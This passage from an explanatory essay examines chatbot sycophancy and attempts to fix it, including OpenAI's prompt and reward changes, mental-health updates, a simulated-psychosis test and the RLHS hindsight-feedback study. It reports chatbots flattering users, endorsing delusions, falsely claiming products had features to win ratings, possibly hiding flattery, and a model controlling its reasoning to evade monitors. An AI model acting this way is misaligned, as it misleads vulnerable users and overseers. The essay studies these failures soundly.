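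To build such a probe, researchers would need examples in which how people feel differs from how well they are doing, such as descriptions of strangers who are elated but heading for a relapse, and of others who are miserable but recovering. They could train the probe on those descriptions, then test it on conversations in which a user wants praise, analyzing the replies that gave praise separately. If the probe could tell the strangers apart but found no sign of risk in those conversations, the most likely explanation would be that the model had failed to detect the risk. If the probe found the risk just as clearly when the model praised the user as when it asked a question, the cause of the praise would have to lie in later processing, and the researchers could start silencing attention heads to find it.

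## What changed when developers tried to correct the behaviour

Developers have changed their chatbots several times to make them flatter less. Each change can serve as a rough experiment, since researchers can't yet probe a chatbot for how it represents a user's interests. If adding a sentence about honesty to the system prompt is enough to restore good advice, the model probably already represented those interests accurately. If flattery keeps coming back in new forms, the changes probably haven't addressed its cause.

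An instruction that reduces flattery might work only by drawing attention to a danger the model had missed, so its success does not show that the model already understood what was good for users. Retraining is even harder to interpret, because it can teach a model things it did not know. Even if the model's idea of wellbeing is sound, flattery may return because the developer still rewards approval or because customers asked for a warmer product.

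### Two system prompts

OpenAI's first repair, in April 2025, changed only ChatGPT's instructions. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports the wording from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing it. The prompt of 25 April told ChatGPT to match the user's vibe, adapt to their tone and preferences, and show "genuine curiosity". The prompt of 28 April banned baseless flattery and told ChatGPT to be direct, and warm but honest. A fuller copy of the new prompt, in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), also tells ChatGPT to ask a general follow-up question when that is natural, but no more than one unless the user requests more.

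OpenAI ruled out the old system prompt's wording as the cause of the flattery, according to an update Willison (2025) added to his post, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Other observers reported that the line about vibes had been in the prompt for much longer, and OpenAI described the new prompt as a temporary workaround while it restored the earlier model.

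The new prompt could still have helped, but OpenAI published no figures on its effect. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, called the change an "antidote", though the company later acknowledged that system prompts have less effect than post-training. OpenAI began rolling back the model the day after the prompt change, so users soon had a different model as well as different instructions. We therefore don't know whether a few sentences of new instructions were enough to restore good advice.

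Neither passage mentions what is good for the user. An assistant could follow the new passage by dropping "I am so proud of you" and asking how the user feels about the decision. A sensible friend would ask more questions than that, and would ask about the medicine first.

### GPT-5's lower score

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that it had also trained the model not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to do so.

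OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out sycophantic replies. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 14.5%, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 5.2%, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 4.0%. OpenAI also compared random samples of replies to real users in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

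The fixed test has much the same weakness as the A/B test that misled OpenAI in April, because the company rewarded low sycophancy scores and then used such scores to check the result. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both sets of scores, or how often people agreed with the grader. The comparison on real traffic is better evidence because nobody chose those messages to suit the test, but it still depends on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy.

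Cheng and colleagues, however, used a different measure and found that GPT-5 explicitly endorsed what the user had done about twice as often as GPT-4o did when giving personal advice. They may have tested a different version of GPT-5 from the one most ChatGPT users had, and an endorsement can be deserved. Still, OpenAI's figures don't show that GPT-5 had become less likely to take the user's side in a family quarrel.

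Customers also complained that GPT-5 was too formal, so OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" soon after the launch. In a notice that a user copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it had not before. Praising questions regardless of their quality is unwarranted, but it is unlikely to do anyone much harm.

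### Replies to people in distress

A model can flatter less and still be bad for someone in a crisis. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to handle signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI claims in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing example replies, analysing the chatbot's answers or rating them. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

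| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards on hard cases | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The headline claim comes from the first column. The first and second columns both compare the October model with the GPT-5 of 15 August, and language models did the grading in the second. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, so their smaller figures don't directly contradict OpenAI's own. The clinicians' figures are probably the best evidence in the table, because people with medical training read the replies. But OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another on only 71%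 to 77% of judgements about whether a reply was acceptable. A score of 92% therefore means that the replies usually followed OpenAI's written standards, and a given psychiatrist might reject more of them.

The traffic figures are estimates of rare events. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, that would be 350,000 and 750,000 people respectively. A system that looks for such rare conversations will also flag many harmless ones, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially.

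The August model's low score of 27% was to be expected, because OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly. But OpenAI had just reported a large drop in sycophancy for GPT-5, so the score does show that its sycophancy test had missed a class of bad replies.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives some indirect evidence about what the update changed. In the seven weeks between the two versions, the score on mental health rose by 65 percentage points, while accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. The replies evidently improved without a better general memory for facts, which fits the idea that the earlier version already knew enough to reply well but failed to detect the danger or act on it. However, the factual questions were not about psychiatry, and the clinicians' example replies may have taught the model something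 new about caring for a person with delusions.

OpenAI has published examples of the replies it now wants. In one, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The assistant acknowledges their fear, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. In another, a user prefers talking to chatbots over people, and the assistant replies that they deserve connection with others too. Both replies end with a question that invites the user to keep chatting. This may be right for someone who is frightened, but it is odder in a reply meant to encourage someone to spend time with other people.

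### Eleven models and a simulated patient

Outsiders have also tested such conversations, on a much smaller scale. In August 2025, one researcher tested eleven models for about $100. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote nine characters with worsening psychosis, and xAI's Grok-4 played each of them for twelve messages without telling the model under test that the user was simulated. Grok-4 then graded the replies, partly using criteria that another model had drawn from a therapy manual.

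DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and encouraged a simulated patient who talked of jumping off a peak to see whether he could fly. GPT-4o also went along with delusions, but began to object as the user's plans became plainly self-destructive. GPT-5, tested before its October update, was clearly better than GPT-4o. This is some independent support for OpenAI's claim of progress, although one AI system both played the patients and graded the answers. A reader also objected that the simulated patients wrote long, perfectly spelled messages, whereas real users in such conversations often type little more than "yes" or "okay".

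Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did well on this test but badly on Spiral-Bench, a similar test whose simulated user is curious and excited. The researcher suspected the results differed because his own characters were all under obvious stress, having lost a job or a marriage. When he pasted messages from both tests into Claude's ordinary website, only the excited ones produced wild replies. If he is right, the model could respond well to a person losing touch with reality but detected the problem mainly when the person was unhappy, so it could easily miss a user who has stopped taking their tablets and feels wonderful.

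The test also showed that whether a response counts as better depends on the standard used to judge it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 contradicted users most firmly, and once told a user that he needed immediate clinical help, not validation. The therapy manual instead recommends gentle questions about how a belief affects the patient's life, which models were generally poor at asking. Training a model only to contradict users firmly would raise its score for contradiction but might lower its score against the manual.

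### Rating advice after its consequences

In all these repairs, somebody had to judge a reply without knowing what happened to the user afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the training target by delaying the rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between products such as televisions. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, whereas in hindsight training the customer first decides what to buy and finds out whether it meets their needs. A language model played the customer and simulated the consequences during training.

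The difference between the two ratings can be written as two sums over possible outcomes *s*:

rating after the chat = sum of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

rating in hindsight = sum of *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

*U*(*s*) is how good outcome *s* is for the customer, and *b*(*s*) is how likely the customer thinks that outcome is after talking to the chatbot. *P*(*s*) is how likely the outcome is according to a simulator that has not seen the conversation. Liang and colleagues scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the feature the customer needed as −1. They scored any other purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

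Suppose the cheapest television with an 8K screen costs $800, and the chatbot falsely claims that a $1,000 set has one. The set would be worth 0.8 to the customer with an 8K screen, but is worth −1 without it. A customer who is 90% sure of the claim expects a value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.62, and gives a good rating. The chatbot can raise this expected value by making the customer more confident, but that doesn't change the actual value. The simulator may make mistakes too, but they don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone.

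As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had 8K screens, although its prompt contained the correct information. The version trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the products on offer was suitable. Liang and colleagues had changed only the feedback, so a lack of information can't explain the false claims.

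They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once people had learned whether their purchases met their needs, the first chatbot's rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% with the first and 23% with the second. An A/B test based on immediate ratings, like OpenAI's in April, would have shown almost no difference between them.

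Simulating whether someone will relapse is much harder than simulating whether a television has the right screen. The result would also depend on when the simulation stopped. Two weeks after giving up the tablets, the user feels wonderful and would probably praise the assistant for its support, but after six months they might not. Anyone who builds the simulator must understand what happens to people who stop their medicine and which consequences matter to them. A chatbot could also earn good hindsight ratings by making people easier to satisfy, the flaw Hibbard found in his own proposal.

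Honesty about products did not carry over strongly to a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the model trained on hindsight 66.7%.

### Rules and tests in late 2026

OpenAI's rules now cover wellbeing more directly than they did in April 2025. In October 2025, it updated its Model Spec to say explicitly that models should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. It also promised to test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says a model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains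 the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages these users to take breaks during long sessions.

These rules mostly concern what the chatbot writes. A company could follow them and still choose between two versions of a model by counting how often people come back, as OpenAI partly did in April 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. That promise is more relevant to the choice between versions, but outsiders can't easily tell when the company has kept it.

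The tests have improved too. OpenAI now uses simulated users who react to what the model writes over a long conversation, and it grades every reply instead of only the last. On these tests, GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Other tests cover danger that no single message reveals, and OpenAI has added a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This is a direct attempt to fix an error of detection. But the conversation tests count only replies that break OpenAI's safety policies, so they would presumably miss ordinary flattery, such as telling a user that a dull novel is brilliant.

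Other companies report similar progress. Anthropic, for example, said its own tests scored its Claude 4.5 models 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

Independent results are less reassuring, though the evidence is thin. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a web page that collects benchmark results, listed sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 68%, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 16%. With 100 items, chance alone would not usually produce a gap as large as the 19 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. But different tests of sycophancy often rank models differently, and this one doesn't measure whether GPT-5.2 gives worse advice to someone in a crisis. Still, the results suggest that newer models aren't less sycophantic by every measure.

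### Whether developers have only hidden the symptoms

Goldman reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, warned during the April episode that telling a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only the obvious kind. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the same worry about GPT-5. Its author accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but fears that training will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, which would be more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly predict that new failures will keep replacing the ones developers suppress.

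Some evidence supports the worry that training against flattery pushes it into a subtler form. GPT-5 had a high rate of endorsement in Cheng and colleagues' test, and in Batista and Griffiths's guessing game, an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 kept people attached to wrong guesses without being told to compliment them. Neither result shows that the training caused these habits, because the models could have had them before it. To show that, a researcher would need to compare copies of one model from before and after the training, using tests for both obvious and subtle flattery.

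The improvement in conversations about psychosis and suicide was still more than cosmetic. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, an encouraging reply can itself do harm, and replacing it with a sensible one helps, whatever else remains in the network. The clinicians found fewer bad replies, and GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in the small independent test. Bowen Wan and Mathias Habib died months after the October update, and if their families' allegations are true, serious failures continued. Her case involved GPT-4o, however, and two deaths are too few to show whether such failures had become rarer.

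Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to check for flattery. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring, not from conversations about wellbeing. Still, a model that had learned to flatter discreetly might show fewer signs of it in its reasoning. Testers could instead try cases unlike those developers train on, such as an elated user who shows no sign of distress and asks only for support.
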